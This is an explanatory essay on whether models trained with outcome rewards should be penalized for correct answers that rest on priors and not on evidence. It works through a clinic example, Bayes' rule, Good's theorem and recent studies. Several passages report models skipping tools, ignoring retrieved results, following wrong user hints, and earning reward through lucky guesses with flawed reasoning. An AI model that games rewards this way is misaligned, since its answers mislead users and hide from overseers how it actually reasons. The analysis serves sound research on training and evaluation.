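# Should correct answers reached without consulting the evidence be penalized?

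## What it means to answer without consulting the evidence

Machine-learning models often have to answer questions about a particular case, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, whether a payment is fraudulent, or who wrote a document. A model can get the answer right by examining the case, or by giving the answer that usually holds for cases of that kind. People who train and test models disagree about how much credit a correct answer deserves when the model produced it without examining the case.

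Suppose doctors refer 1,000 patients to a clinic for a disease, and 950 of them have it. The clinic's test is right for 90% of the patients who have the disease and 90% of those who don't. A model that ignores the test and says every patient has the disease gets 950 answers right, while one that repeats each patient's test result gets 900 right. A fixed reward per correct answer therefore favors the model that ignores the test, even though it gets all 50 healthy patients wrong. Whoever sets the reward can accept this, penalize the model for ignoring the test, or score the answers another way.

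### Priors, evidence and Bayes' rule

The *prior* is the answer a model would give before examining the case. *Evidence* is information the model could examine about the particular case, such as an image, a document or a test result. An answer is *prior-driven* if it would have been the same whatever the evidence was, and *evidence-driven* if it depends on the evidence.

*Prevalence*, also called the base rate, is the share of positive cases in a population, here 95%. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that a test calls positive, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases that it calls negative. Both are 90% here. Statisticians generally treat these two as stable properties of a test, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, while the chance that a given positive or negative result is correct moves with prevalence. For the 1,000 cases the counts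 come out like this:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is yes | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Answer is no | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Bayes' rule combines the prior and the evidence into the *posterior*, the probability of an answer once both have counted. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, and Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, teach it to eye doctors in this form:

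posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often a result occurs in patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs in patients without it. A negative result occurs in 10% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it, so its ratio is 1/9. The prior odds of disease are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. A negative result lowers them to 19/9, about 2.1 to 1, which is a probability of 68%. This matches the table, where 95 of the 140 patients with a negative result have the disease. A positive result has a ratio of 9 and raises the odds to 171 to 1, a probability of 99.4%.

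"Yes" is therefore still the better guess after a negative test. A model that read every result and applied Bayes' rule correctly would give the same 1,000 answers as the model that read none. Its answers are prior-driven under the definition above, even though it consulted all the evidence. Only the probabilities behind its answers (99.4% for some patients, 68% for others) distinguish it from the always-yes model, so a scoring program that receives only the word "yes" cannot tell the two apart.

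### Where the prior comes from

The word "prior" covers different things, and the case for a penalty is much stronger for some of them than for others. The 95% in the example is a known frequency in a known population. Bayes' rule calls for exactly that number, so docking a model for using it would penalize sound reasoning, at least while the population stays the same. The resulting errors do fall unevenly, though. *MoBayes* (2026) tested a diagnostic system that keeps the Bayesian calculation separate from the language model, once with real disease frequencies as the prior and once with every disease equally likely. On a small sample of 50 cases, the uniform prior did better on rare diseases and worse on those of medium prevalence. The real frequencies gave rare diseases such low starting probabilities that their distinctive symptoms could not always compensate. Overall the choice of prior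 mattered little, because the system asks at least twelve questions before it decides, and by then the patient's answers outweigh the prior.

A model that names the capital of Australia without running a search has consulted nothing, but its answer rests on many texts it processed in training. This stored knowledge is old evidence, and how much it should count depends on how reliable it was to begin with and whether the world has changed since. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) takes this approach by writing out what a model recalls as notes and giving each note only as much weight as its known reliability supports. On questions where the supplied text was wrong, these notes let a Qwen model answer correctly 67.0% of the time and a Llama model 32.2%. But memory can also lead a model to reject good evidence. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined math problems in which a model's own reasoning contradicted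 the output of a tool such as a calculator. For every combination of four models and four datasets, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the tool was right and the model overrode it.

A model can also answer from cues in the wording of a question, which may have no connection with the truth. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents and asked models to search them for facts such as who wrote an invented set of tables. In one condition, the user added a guess, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. The guess was wrong, and the experimenters had chosen it without regard to anything the user might know. It cut the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42.0, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Correct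 guesses generally raised accuracy, so a model that relies on the user's hint gets some answers right this way, but few people would want to reward it for them. The judgment is harder outside the laboratory, because a user who offers a guess often knows something.

The boundaries between these kinds of prior are not sharp. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audit models that assess depression from interview transcripts and raise the possibility that a model has merely learned that most people in one collection of interviews report no sleep trouble. That frequency describes one assembled dataset and may not hold for another clinic's patients. A benchmark's mix of cases can therefore be as accidental as a hint in the question.

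### Never looking, ignoring, and looking only to confirm

Models also fail to use evidence in more than one way, and final accuracy does not distinguish between them. The simplest is not looking at the evidence at all. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave models a small table with one decisive entry missing, told them that missing meant unknown, and offered a single tool call that would supply the entry. Qwen3-32B committed to an unsupported answer in 33 of 512 responses, while Gemma 4 made the call all 512 times. Each visible prompt had two hidden completions, one in which the unsupported answer was correct and one in which it was wrong. In a separate run of 64 cases, Qwen gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 11 were right by accident and 10 were wrong. Nothing visible to the model distinguished the two groups, but a penalty for wrong answers would apply only to the second.

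Declining to consult the evidence can be reasonable when consulting it has a downside. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), models could inspect a safety report before deploying a product. Across the main scenarios, o3 inspected it 48% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time. In a smaller set of scenarios, all four models always inspected the report when doing so lost them no points, but their inspection rates fell to between 18% and 72% when it lost them 60. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. If a problem always causes a failed launch and inspection always catches it in time, giving up 60 points to inspect is worthwhile only when the chance of a problem exceeds 40%. It seems less defensible that inspection rates changed by at most 21 percentage points when the stated chance of a problem rose from 10%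 to 70%.

A model may instead obtain the evidence and then answer as if it had not. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured this separately from never looking, using 750 tasks in which a tool returned a value that contradicted what a model would probably remember. The 19 models tested skipped the tool on about 12% to 29% of tasks. All but two called the tool and ignored the result on fewer than 6% of tasks, though Llama-3.1-8B did so on 30%. Skipping was therefore the more common fault for nearly every model on these short tasks. Ignoring the evidence seems more common in longer work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the traces of research agents in eight scientific domains and found that in 68% of traces the agent gathered a result and went on without incorporating it. The exact figure deserves some caution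 because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models that the agents ran on, labeled those traces, and because all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

"Ignoring" may also be too harsh a word. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that models could interpret a decisive piece of evidence and locate it in a full experimental record, but could not work out what each of their candidate hypotheses predicted. Penalizing an agent in that position for inattention would address the wrong fault, because the agent has read the evidence but cannot work out how to use it.

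The remaining failure is to look only for confirmation. In Peter Wason's classic 1960 study, 29 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing further triples. The rule was "increasing order." Participants whose first announced rule was right had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first rule was wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on a version of the game. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models that tried to disprove their guesses found the rule more often. Telling the models to consider opposites or counterexamples raised their average discovery rate from 42% to 56%.

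A test that fits the current guess can still be useful. Suppose the guess is "increasing" and the true rule is "increasing by two." The triple 1-5-9 fits the guess but gets a "no," which refutes the guess. A search is empty when no result would have changed the answer, as when search agents retrieve documents only to confirm what they already had in memory.

One wrong hint can cause any of these failures. When Xiao and Yu traced the hint's effect at each stage, they found that GPT-5.6 Luna mostly stopped retrieving the documents that contradicted it. Qwen3-Next still retrieved many of them but opened far fewer, and GLM-5 opened them about as often as before but still made errors. Reading more doesn't guarantee better answers either. When MiniMax M2.5 was told to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, it opened contrary documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

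Sometimes there is little evidence to consult. Xu and colleagues describe an interview that never touched on sleep, from which a model correctly predicted no sleep disturbance. Using a panel of language models as judges, they estimate that 69.2% to 96.9% of correct predictions lacked sufficient support in the transcript, depending on the model and the prompt. They note that this does not show how the model arrived at its answers. Guesses based on little evidence can still be right fairly often. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) presented a clinical model with 150 situations in which the evidence was incomplete. The model committed to a decision in 93 of them and was right in 70 of those.

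### What an outcome reward pays for

Reinforcement learning shapes much of this behavior. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Under an *outcome reward*, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and is typically 1 if it is and 0 if not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such rewards are easy to compute wherever a program can check answers, but do not show which step caused success or failure. The update therefore reinforces everything the model did in a successful attempt, including skipping a check.

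*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four cups, one of which hides a red cylinder. An agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. If the agent guesses cup 4 and is lucky, it earns the reward for a correct answer. It also earns that reward if it lifts another cup before answering. In the paper's version, the reward shrinks slightly with every step, so the lucky guess earns a little more.

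Over many attempts, an outcome reward favors checking over guessing. An agent that guesses between two cups is wrong half the time, while an agent that lifts one more cup is hardly ever wrong, so the careful agent gets a higher average reward. But the reward penalizes a guess only when it is wrong. If 95% of cases are positive, a model that always answers yes gets the full reward 19 times out of 20.

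A model can reach the right answer for a bad reason especially easily when there are only two possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared mathematical problems with the task of choosing the better of two responses. In mathematics, right answers seldom came with faulty reasoning. In the two-way choice, correct picks came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a smaller model trained for the task. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) use "lucky guess" only for a correct diagnosis whose stated reasoning contradicts the patient's record. With plain prompting, such guesses made up between 6% and 26% of predictions across eight models.

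The alternative is a *process reward*, which scores the steps taken, such as whether the model gathered evidence and used it. It gives feedback on each step rather than one number at the end, as an outcome reward does. But it is harder to collect. It is also easier to hack if badly specified, meaning that a model can earn it in a way its designers did not intend.

People who accept all of this still draw different conclusions. Some would keep rewarding the outcome, because the user needs a correct answer and a good prior is a legitimate way to reach one. Others would reward the use of evidence, because a model that never examines the case will fail on the patients who differ from the rest. A third group would neither reward nor penalize the reasoning, but would change the scoring or the mix of cases so that ignoring the evidence no longer scores well. They disagree about whether a model that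 relies on its prior stays accurate when prevalence changes, whether anyone can reliably detect that a model used the evidence, what models learn when developers reward the process, and what the answer is for.

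## Why ignoring the evidence can give more correct answers

In the clinic example, always saying yes gives 950 correct answers, and following the test gives 900. Switching from "always yes" to the test corrects the answers for 45 healthy patients but introduces wrong answers for 95 sick patients. The test is equally reliable for both groups, but it makes more errors on sick patients because there are nineteen times as many of them.

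### The break-even point

A model that always says yes is right as often as the disease occurs. A model that follows the test is right about the sick patients whom the test detects and the healthy patients whom it clears:

accuracy of following the test = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Both models are right about sick patients with a positive result, so those patients cancel out of the comparison. Following the test gives more correct answers only if

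(1 − prevalence) × specificity > prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

The left side is the share of patients who are healthy and test negative, and the right side is the share who are sick and test negative. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the inequality holds whenever prevalence is below 90%. At 80% prevalence, following the test gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and always saying yes gets 800, and at 90% prevalence the two tie. Above that, a test has to be very good to do better than always saying yes. At 95% prevalence, even a test that never called a healthy patient sick would have to detect more than 94.7% of the sick ones.

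For a rare condition, the most accurate rule that ignores the test is to always answer "no." Following the test gives more correct answers only if prevalence × sensitivity exceeds (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least the 1950s. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) addressed clinicians who were using questionnaires and test scores to classify patients. They argued that a test is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rates would, because experience tables alone often allow quite accurate predictions. They also complained that published reports on tests almost never gave the base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test met this standard.

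The same test can be more accurate than ignoring its results in one population but not in another. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of teaching slides, gives figures for one scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire. When 45% of the people tested belonged to the group the scale is meant to identify, a cutoff score of 100 classified 88% of people correctly. "Betting the base rate," which means giving everyone the more common answer, classified 55% correctly. When the group made up 16%, both methods classified 84% correctly. The scale identified everyone in the group, but it also wrongly flagged 19% of the other people, and these false alarms were about as numerous as the group itself. Lowering the cutoff to 90 produced more false alarms and reduced accuracy to 74%, ten points below betting the base rate.

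The break-even condition is equivalent to requiring that the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of a negative result be less than 1, which means that a negative result would change a Bayesian's answer from yes to no. In the clinic it does not, because the prior outweighs a single negative result. There are only four ways to turn one positive or negative result into an answer, and the two not yet counted do far worse. Doing the opposite of the test gets 100 right, and always saying no gets 50. Looking at this test therefore cannot raise accuracy, however well the model reasons about it.

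A second test could change the Bayesian's answer. Suppose each patient takes another test of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first. Two negative results bring the odds of disease down from 19 to 1 to 19 to 81, a probability of 19%, so the Bayesian now says no. About 50 patients in 1,000 would get two negatives, roughly 40 of them healthy, and total accuracy would rise to about 98.1%. Evidence that is worthless alone can therefore be valuable in combination, and anyone who values each piece separately will undervalue consulting the evidence. But a second test that repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing, and Vrieze warns that valid, independent evidence is rare.

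### When one mistake costs more than the other

All of this assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is rarely true in a clinic. A wrong yes may put a healthy person through an operation, while a wrong no may send a sick person home. Let the harm from a wrong no be 1 and the harm from a wrong yes be *k*.

Among the 140 patients with a negative result, 45 are healthy and 95 are sick. Answering yes for all of them incurs a penalty of 45*k*, and answering no incurs a penalty of 95, so "no" is better once *k* exceeds about 2.1. Among the 860 with a positive result, 5 are healthy and 855 are sick, so "yes" is better until *k* reaches 171. A model that has not seen the results must give all 1,000 patients the same answer, which should switch from yes to no when *k* passes 19.

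| Cost of a wrong yes (*k*) | Lowest cost without looking | Lowest cost with the test | Saving per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 (yes to all) | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 250 (yes to all) | 120 | 130 |
| 19 | 950 (either answer) | 190 | 760 |
| 50 | 950 (no to all) | 345 | 605 |
| 200 | 950 (no to all) | 950 | 0 |

Consulting the evidence changes some answers when *k* is between 2.1 and 171. Up to 19, it changes some answers from yes to no. Above 19, a model that ignored the evidence would say no to everyone, and consulting it changes most of those answers to yes. The benefit is greatest at 19, where yes and no are equally good choices based on the prior alone.

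Unequal losses can also favor ignoring the evidence. If missing the disease is worse than treating a healthy person, *k* is below 1, and "yes to everyone" is even safer than when the losses are equal. Vrieze gives an example with a rare outcome, suicide among patients who have increased suicidal thoughts and a plan but deny any intention to act on it. About 1% of them will die by suicide. With one set of invented losses (225 for an unprevented suicide, 100 for an unnecessary hospital stay), the average loss per patient is 99 if everyone is hospitalized and 2.25 if no one is. With another set (1,000 and 1), it is 0.99 if everyone is hospitalized and 10 if no one is. The better policy changes even though the base rate and the evidence about each patient stay the same. Vrieze asks who the stakeholders are and how anyone should measure and weigh their losses. A developer who gives a fixed reward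 for each correct answer has already answered that question by setting *k* to 1, perhaps without noticing.

### Why free evidence should never hurt

Looking at the evidence does not raise the cost at any value of *k* in the table. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this result for agents that update by Bayes' rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Deciding after seeing free evidence gives such an agent an expected utility at least as high as deciding before, and strictly higher if there is some chance that the evidence will change which act is best.

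The proof is short, and the clinic with *k* = 5 contains the whole idea:

| | Cost of saying yes | Cost of saying no |
|---|---|---|
| 860 patients with a positive result | 25 | 855 |
| 140 patients with a negative result | 225 | 95 |
| All 1,000 patients | 250 | 950 |

An agent that has not looked at the evidence must choose the same column for every row, and its lowest possible loss is 250. An agent that has looked can choose a column for each row separately, which reduces the loss to 25 + 95 = 120. Choosing row by row can never be worse, because the agent can still pick the same column every time.

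Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the general version. Let *K* stand for the possible states of the world, *e* for the possible results and *a* for the available acts. The part of an act's expected utility that comes from cases with result *e* is

g(e, a) = sum over K of Pr(e given K) × Pr(K) × utility of a in K

For each act *a*, an agent that decides now adds up g(e, a) over all results *e*, then chooses the act with the largest total. An agent that looks first chooses the act with the highest expected utility after each result. By Bayes' rule, that is the act with the largest g(e, a), so this agent's total is the sum of the largest terms. That sum is never smaller than the largest total from a single act.

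Good cited Lindley (1965) and Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) as partial forerunners. Skyrms adds Savage, who proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Frank Ramsey, who sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. Ramsey's argument uses a graph of the expected utility of the best available act against the probability of the uncertain proposition. The curve never bends downward. Evidence raises or lowers the probability but doesn't change its average. In the clinic, 95% becomes 99.4% for 860 patients and 68% for the other 140, which still averages to 95%. Where the curve bends upward, the average expected utility at the two new probabilities is greater than the expected utility at the original one.

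This picture also shows why the test is useless when *k* is 1. With only two possible answers, the curve is two straight lines that meet in a V. When *k* is 1, only accuracy counts and the bottom of the V is at 50%, so 68% and 99.4% are on the same line and consulting the test gains nothing. When *k* is 5, the bottom is at 83%, between the two, and consulting the test helps. Ramsey assumed a continuous range of acts rather than two. The curve then bends everywhere, so any relevant evidence has some value. A model that has to state a probability is closer to Ramsey's case than one that has to answer yes or no.

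### Where the guarantee stops

Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. One is that the evidence is free. With *k* at 5, the test saves the equivalent of 130 wrong noes per 1,000 cases, so it stops being worthwhile once each look uses resources worth more than 0.13 of a wrong no. Another assumption is that looking at the evidence doesn't change the facts. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

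The agent must also expect to reason properly once it has the evidence. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to receive a brain parasite that will make them believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. That prisoner should decline to look. The clinic example gives a rough estimate of how much doubt is enough to justify not looking. If *k* is 5, the agent's loss per 1,000 cases is 120 if it reads the results correctly, 1,080 if it reads every result backwards, and 250 if it doesn't look. An agent that sees more than about a 13.5% chance that it will read the results backwards therefore does better to answer from the prior. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a case in which rationality itself recommends refusing free evidence or only good management of one's own irrationality.

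The theorem also depends on which decision theory one uses. Under evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on how good the news is that one has performed it, whether or not the act causes the good outcome. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that the theorem fails under this theory. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the subject would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. She now offers the subject a look inside the opaque box, and says that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An evidential decision theorist foresees taking both boxes after looking, whatever is inside. Taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so they refuse to look.

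Another disputed exception concerns agents that hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose an agent has no idea whether a proposition is true, so its probability for the proposition ranges from 0 to 1. Somebody tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight and announces only whether "heads" and the proposition have the same truth value. Either announcement spreads the agent's probability for heads from exactly one half to the entire range from 0 to 1. A cautious agent that judges each bet by its worst case would accept a favorable bet on heads before the announcement but refuse it afterwards, so it has a reason to avoid hearing the announcement. Some people conclude that even evidence that takes no effort to obtain can be harmful, and others that this kind of caution is a bad decision rule.

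Of these exceptions, only the time or money it takes to look and the agent's doubts about its own reasoning have much to do with an ordinary scan or document. The theorem does not require evidence that settles anything for certain. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves for observations that only make a proposition more probable, such as a blurred image, and then shows that a weaker condition is enough. The agent needs only to regard the coming change in its beliefs as learning, so that its present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

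In the clinic, the model that follows the test gets 50 fewer answers right than the always-yes model because it answers "no" after a negative result, even though disease is still more likely than not. In general, a model may score lower with the evidence than from the prior alone because it misread the evidence, neglected the base rate, or was hindered by the act of looking. Luck can also produce this pattern in a small sample. So can mistaken beliefs about the prevalence or the test, since the theorem guarantees an improvement only according to the agent's own probabilities. A low score for the model that looks is therefore a poor argument against looking, though it may be a decent argument for using the prior until someone has fixed the model.

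### How people misread evidence

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen saw fellow psychologists make one of these mistakes by treating a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy (how often people who show the sign have the diagnosis). The same confusion can occur with negative results. In the clinic, 90% of healthy patients test negative, but only 45 of the 140 patients who test negative (32%) are healthy. A doctor who confused the two figures would be 90% sure that each patient who tested negative was healthy, when about two thirds of them were not.

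Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*, and the best-known medical case involves mammograms. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* recounts how David Eddy asked about 100 physicians about a patient with a 1% risk of breast cancer and a mammogram that indicated cancer. The test detected 79.2% of cancers and correctly cleared 90.4% of patients without cancer. The patient's probability of cancer is then only 7.7%, because so many more women are healthy that most positive results are false alarms. Anyone who mistook the 79.2% detection rate for that probability would give an answer about ten times too high. Eddy reported base-rate errors among the physicians.

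Doctors still make such errors. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found base-rate neglect, in varying degrees, in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios. In one scenario, the patient had a 5% prior probability of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The CT scan had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%, so a positive scan raises the probability to only about 15%. A surgeon who believed every scan would be correct for 75.5% of patients, compared with 95% for a surgeon who never diagnosed a fracture. Few patients would choose the second surgeon, because a missed fracture can do harm that accuracy doesn't measure.

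"Neglect" is probably too strong a word in general. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* (2017) describes base rates as often underused but not entirely neglected, and notes that many experiments simply give participants a written summary of the rates. People are more sensitive to base rates they have experienced directly. *Equating Inverse Probabilities* notes that in the studies where participants did use base rates, the experimenters had supplied the rates, and even irrelevant ones influenced the answers. Language models may also be more sensitive to base rates they have encountered directly, though this is a guess from the human results. A model trained on thousands of cases has encountered the base rate directly, while one that reads "95% of patients have this disease" in a prompt has only a written summary.

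There is also a philosophical objection to treating every departure from the base rate as an error. Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticizes a survey of the field by Koehler for not separating the claim that a person *may* use a base rate as the probability for an individual case from the claim that a person *must*. Levi also points to the choice of reference class, the group whose base rate one uses. The clinic's 95% is the rate among everyone doctors refer there, but a particular patient's doctor might refer people on the slightest suspicion, and the rate among that doctor's patients could be much lower. This smaller group resembles the patient more closely, but the clinic knows its rate less precisely because it has seen fewer such people. A model that gives less weight to the 95% in such a case may be reasoning well.

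### How language models misread evidence

In the clinic, somebody has already measured how often sick and healthy patients test positive. A model often has to work out such figures for itself, and the seven language models in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* struggled to do so. The experimenters built artificial organisms with 20 genes, three external signals and three observable traits, then gave each organism one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The models could raise, lower or block genes and watch what happened. Each model had to name the fault and then propose an intervention to restore health. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but identified the fault in only 55% of them.

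The experimenters knew the wiring, so they could simulate every possible fault under every possible experiment and rule out several explanations for the models' wrong diagnoses. Available experiments could identify the true fault in 53 of the 60 organisms. Running more experiments didn't help a given model either. Diagnoses were correct in 26% of sessions with more experiments than the model's median, and in 29% of sessions with fewer. In 43 organisms, some experiment could separate the true fault from a rival that initially fitted just as well. The models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but their diagnosis was right in 30% of those sessions. They typically ran another 16 experiments after the first informative one, so the evidence had not arrived too late. One agent suspected a gene labeled G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted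 the true fault better than G008, but the agent still blamed G008 14 experiments later.

The 91% figure should be read with a little care, because one informative result may rule out one rival but not the others. In a follow-up, the experimenters avoided this problem by giving models only two candidate faults, along with the full record of a session and the reading that each fault predicted for every experiment. The models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the experimenters withheld only the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The predictions correspond to Pr(e given K) in Good's proof, the probability of a result under each state of the world. An agent that cannot work out these probabilities cannot apply Bayes' rule, however much evidence it collects.

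The models also treated uninformative results as evidence. On 43 items, the two faults predicted readings so close together that measurement noise would hide the difference, so the correct answer was that the result showed nothing. Accuracy on these items was between 30% and 53%, because the models usually chose the fault whose predicted reading was numerically nearer to the result. When the models already held a hypothesis, such results led them to abandon it without good reason in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. A model that does this can give fewer correct answers when it consults the evidence than when it ignores it.

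Even so, these agents did much better than blind guessing. Each of 20 genes could be stuck high or low, and each of three signals could be stuck on, which makes 43 possible faults. If all were equally likely, a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. The experiment shows that models waste evidence, but it cannot show that they would do better to ignore the evidence, because the prior was almost useless. All seven models were also weaker than the strongest ones available by late 2026.

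A prior was far more useful in *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026), which gave models case files from real accident and defect investigations. The model requested evidence piece by piece, then either closed the case with a conclusion or left it open and named what was missing. Closing was correct if the official report had determined a cause. In one file, a small aircraft twice failed to climb, then hit trees on its third takeoff. A later compression test found a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable, so the official finding was a loss of power for undetermined reasons. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined but closed the case anyway.

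A rule of always closing the case would have done badly on the main test set. Only 23 of its 64 cases had a determined cause, so the rule would get 36% right, while never closing would get 64%. But these figures depend on where the cases come from. In the full collection, always closing would be right in 110 of 140 cases (79%) from the transport and chemical-safety boards, 19 of 142 aviation cases (13%) from the US National Transportation Safety Board, and 7 of 130 vehicle-defect cases (5%). The untrained Qwen3.5-9B came close to always closing. It closed 81% of the cases it should have closed and left open only 19% of the others.

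Bi and colleagues reported a cleverer rule that also uses no evidence. Closing every case from the boards and leaving the others open gets 54 of the 64 right. Gemini, which read the files, got 47 right. It closed all 23 cases with a determined cause, but also 17 of the 41 without one. GPT-6 Sol got 53 right, and a 9-billion-parameter model that the experimenters had trained on this decision averaged just under 54.

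This does not prove that Gemini misread the files, because the source rule had information that Gemini lacked about how often each source's cases end undetermined. Good's theorem compares an agent with itself before and after looking at the evidence, so it does not cover this comparison. A better sign of trouble comes from a test in which the experimenters removed the items of evidence a conclusion rested on. Gemini's closure rate fell by only 7 percentage points more than when they removed the same number of other items. For a 9-billion-parameter model trained on worked examples of investigations, the difference was 26 points. Some of the removed facts may have remained elsewhere in the files, but that could have affected both models.

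Within a single source, the source rule does no better than chance, averaging 50% over the cases that should close and those that should stay open. On the same measure, Gemini averaged 77% and GPT-6 Sol 73%, although only five of the aviation and vehicle-defect cases combined should close. The files evidently contain information that the source alone does not. An investigator who knew each source's record and also read the files correctly could therefore expect to get more than 54 right.

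## The case for rewarding correct answers however they were reached

People who would reward every correct answer argue that users need the right answer, however the model reached it. If a patient has the disease, "yes" is just as correct from a model that skipped the test. If accuracy is the goal, penalizing some correct answers trains the model toward a different one.

In the clinic, even a small penalty would make training favor a less accurate model. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the developer deducts 6% from prior-driven ones. The always-yes model drops from 950 points to 893, below the 900 of the model that follows the test, which gets 50 fewer answers right. The Bayesian model, which reads every result and still says yes to everyone, would lose the same 6% if the developer identified prior-driven answers by swapping the test results and checking whether the answer changed.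 It could avoid the deduction only by saying no after a negative result, which would make it less accurate. A deduction only for models that never open the results would spare the Bayesian model, but it would also spare a model that opens the results and ignores them.

This argument is stronger for answers that somebody is about to use than for answers in training. A reward in training also makes whatever produced the answer more likely to be used on later cases, even if it was a guess. Defenders of outcome rewards can reply that over many attempts, training drops a guess that is often wrong, as with the two cups. But always saying yes gets more reward than following the clinic's test. Some defenders would accept this because they consider a rule with 95% accuracy a good method for this clinic. Their case then depends on later patients resembling the earlier ones, and on the two kinds of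 mistake being about equally bad.

### Checking answers and checking reasoning

The second argument is practical: feedback on final outcomes is easier to collect in large amounts than step-by-step feedback, which takes substantial human effort (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*). Developers can avoid the human labor by having a model continue many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. But this requires a great deal of computation, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out, and it can be misleading, because a model can make a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

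In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked models' mathematical answers by comparing them with a key. Checking whether the reasoning was sound took more work. They used another language model as a judge, ran it three times on each solution because its verdicts sometimes conflicted, and inspected many of the verdicts by hand.

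How hard it is to fool a check on the answer depends on the task. A model is unlikely to guess a working computer program, but it can guess a short answer. One problem in Wen and colleagues' study concerned rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. That match with the answer key was not good evidence that the model could solve such problems. A yes-or-no diagnosis is much easier to guess than 480. The true answer can also be hard to obtain, since a clinic may need surgery or months of follow-up to establish who had the disease.

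Judgments of reasoning can also be fairly reliable when the question is narrow. In *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge scored how well the cited evidence supported each reason an agent gave for a decision. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of human annotators on a sample of 60 cases, and using a different judge changed the average scores of three trained models by at most about one percentage point. But the judge did not assess whether the reasons together justified the decision.

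### Formulas against experts

A third argument is that frequencies are themselves evidence, and that people who examine the individual often do worse than a formula based on past cases. Psychologists have studied this since the 1920s under the name "clinical versus statistical prediction". *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies that compared the two on health or human behavior, including diagnoses, parole violations and success in training. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the judges were clearly more accurate in 8. A clear difference meant something like 60% correct against 50%.

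The human judges usually had all the information the formula had and some more, and the formula never had more information than the judges. The 8 exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they did not point to a field in which people reliably outperform the formula. More training or experience made little or no difference to how the judges compared with the formula.

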